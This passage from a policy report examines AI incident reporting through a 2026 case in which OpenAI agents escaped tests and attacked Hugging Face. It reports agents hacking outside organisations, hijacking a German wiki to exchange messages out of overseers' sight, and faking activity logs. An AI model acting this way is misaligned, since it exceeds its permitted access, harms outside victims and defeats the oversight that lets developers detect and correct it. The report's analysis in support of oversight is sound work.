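| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI |
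| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | The public |

About eight weeks passed between the first signs inside OpenAI and its public announcement. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in that announcement that Hugging Face had found and stopped the attack before OpenAI got in touch. A victim with weaker security might not have noticed the attack, and the public could then have learned of it later or not at all.

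Earlier accounts of the incident had suggested that one or two agents attacked Hugging Face. METR found that roughly 700 had, and that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026)).

METR and its partner Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, they also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. A risk modeller would particularly want to know how likely a developer is to notice an escape and how fast it can stop one, and the company is still the main source for those numbers.

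#### What officials were told

California's incident rules did not lead to a report on the hack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold". The hack caused no injury or catastrophe and happened during a test, so it was not one of the kinds of incident that SB 53 covers. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That limit is reasonable for an emergency agency, but a register restricted to deaths, injuries and catastrophes will be nearly empty in most years, so it will be of little use for checking a risk model.

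The European Union learned more. OpenAI notified the AI Office, and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, written with Hannes Bastians, argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI's other incidents left an uneven record:

- Its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. OpenAI filed a report, but the European Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.
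- The Commission knew about another incident, called "RubyGems", but had received no formal report on it, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* revealed in September. The law does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their summer incidents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to a Euronews story relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests.

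#### Why incident counts mislead

A homeowner reports storm damage because the insurer will pay for it, but an AI developer that reports an incident gets no payment and may face a penalty. In November, California sued OpenAI over the hack (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)), and the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. OpenAI itself asked California in August to strengthen its law (Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). A stronger law could put OpenAI's competitors under the same duty to disclose.

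The number of known incidents also depends on which developers check their records. Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own records, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests (McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The public count rose within days, although the hacks had happened earlier. KQED points out that silence from other developers does not mean they have had no such incidents.

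Suppose 100 incidents happen in one year and companies detect and report 20% of them. The next year 80 incidents happen, but companies watch their agents more closely and report 50%. Reports double from 20 to 40 while incidents fall by a fifth. In a backtest on the reports, the risk model that predicted a sharp rise would score best.

The unit of counting matters just as much. The Hugging Face breach could count as one incident, 700 attacking agents or, by Hugging Face's first tally, more than 17,000 automated actions. The Decoder reports that METR had earlier documented dozens of cases across the major AI companies. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites an account that puts the number in the tens of thousands. These totals do not necessarily conflict, because a harmless attempt to get round a restriction and a break-in at another company can both count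 as misbehaviour.

Analysts can partly correct for missing reports by comparing two lists. Suppose developers report 40 incidents, victims and outside researchers report 30, and 12 are on both lists. The outsiders found 12 of the developers' 40, or 30%. If their 30 reports also cover 30% of all incidents, there were about 100 in total, including 42 on neither list. The true total is probably higher, because a spectacular incident is likely to appear on both lists and an incident with no outside victim can appear only on the developers' list.

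#### Why it is hard to attribute harm to AI

Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but four more days passed before OpenAI connected the attack to its own models. If criminals had run a downloaded model on a rented computer, no developer would have had records to search. The victim of a fraudulent email usually has even less evidence that AI was involved, since a person could have written the same message.

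Police may also know that a gang used AI without knowing whether the attack would have succeeded anyway. In the ransomware scenario, AI raises the chance of success from 6.4% to 10.4%. In 1,000 attempts, the gangs would succeed 104 times with AI and 64 times without it, so AI would be responsible for about 40 successes. An investigator could seldom tell whether a given attack was one of those 40. Counting all 104 as harm from AI would overstate its effect by a factor of 2.6.

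#### What GovAI proposes

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends seven changes to the American state laws and the EU's rules. Governments would:

- make developers report near misses
- cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases
- require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it
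- specify which data developers must keep
- try out "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early and candid reports
- make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry

The first two would probably have brought the Hugging Face breach within California's law, and they would add the most to an incident record. Keeping data may be difficult, since METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Developers would need to store a copy where the agents cannot reach it.

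A safe harbor, which protects a company from some penalties if it reports promptly, would make the incentive to report more like the incentive to file an insurance claim. It could also shield a careless company, so a government might protect only the act of reporting and leave the company liable for any damage.

To help check a risk model, the reports should also include how many agents each company ran and for how long. Otherwise, an official cannot tell whether incidents doubled because agents became more dangerous or because companies ran twice as many of them.

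Without any new law, California officials could reread any confidential summaries of internal risk that OpenAI filed before July and check whether the company had considered that agents might escape from a test.

### When a ranking is enough

Supporters of quantitative models can answer that an inaccurate model can still be useful. A model that puts every loss at a fifth of its true value still ranks the losses correctly. Murray and colleagues' models suggest that AI helps attackers most with getting into a network, running malicious code and doing the final damage. A company could strengthen its defences at those steps first, even if the dollar figures were badly wrong.

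This is a good answer when the options address the same attack. If analysts compare backups with faster software patching as protection against ransomware, a mistake about the number of gangs changes both estimated benefits by the same proportion.

A ranking can be wrong when the errors differ between options. Suppose ransomware costs $100 million a year and attacks on the power supply have an expected cost of $150 million. A model that understates the first by half and the second by a factor of five would produce estimates of $50 million and $30 million, which puts them in the wrong order. Such a mistake is quite likely when common crimes are ranked against rare disasters, because analysts can backtest the estimates for the crimes but not for the disasters. A ranking also omits any danger that nobody has modelled.

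A ranking also doesn't help a regulator enforce a limit on expected harm. Suppose the limit for an AI model is $500 million a year, and a risk model estimates $200 million but understates every loss by a factor of five. The true figure is $1 billion, so the regulator would approve an AI model with twice the permitted expected harm. Backtests and incident reports could reveal an error of that size for ransomware within a few years, but not for a biological attack that has never happened.
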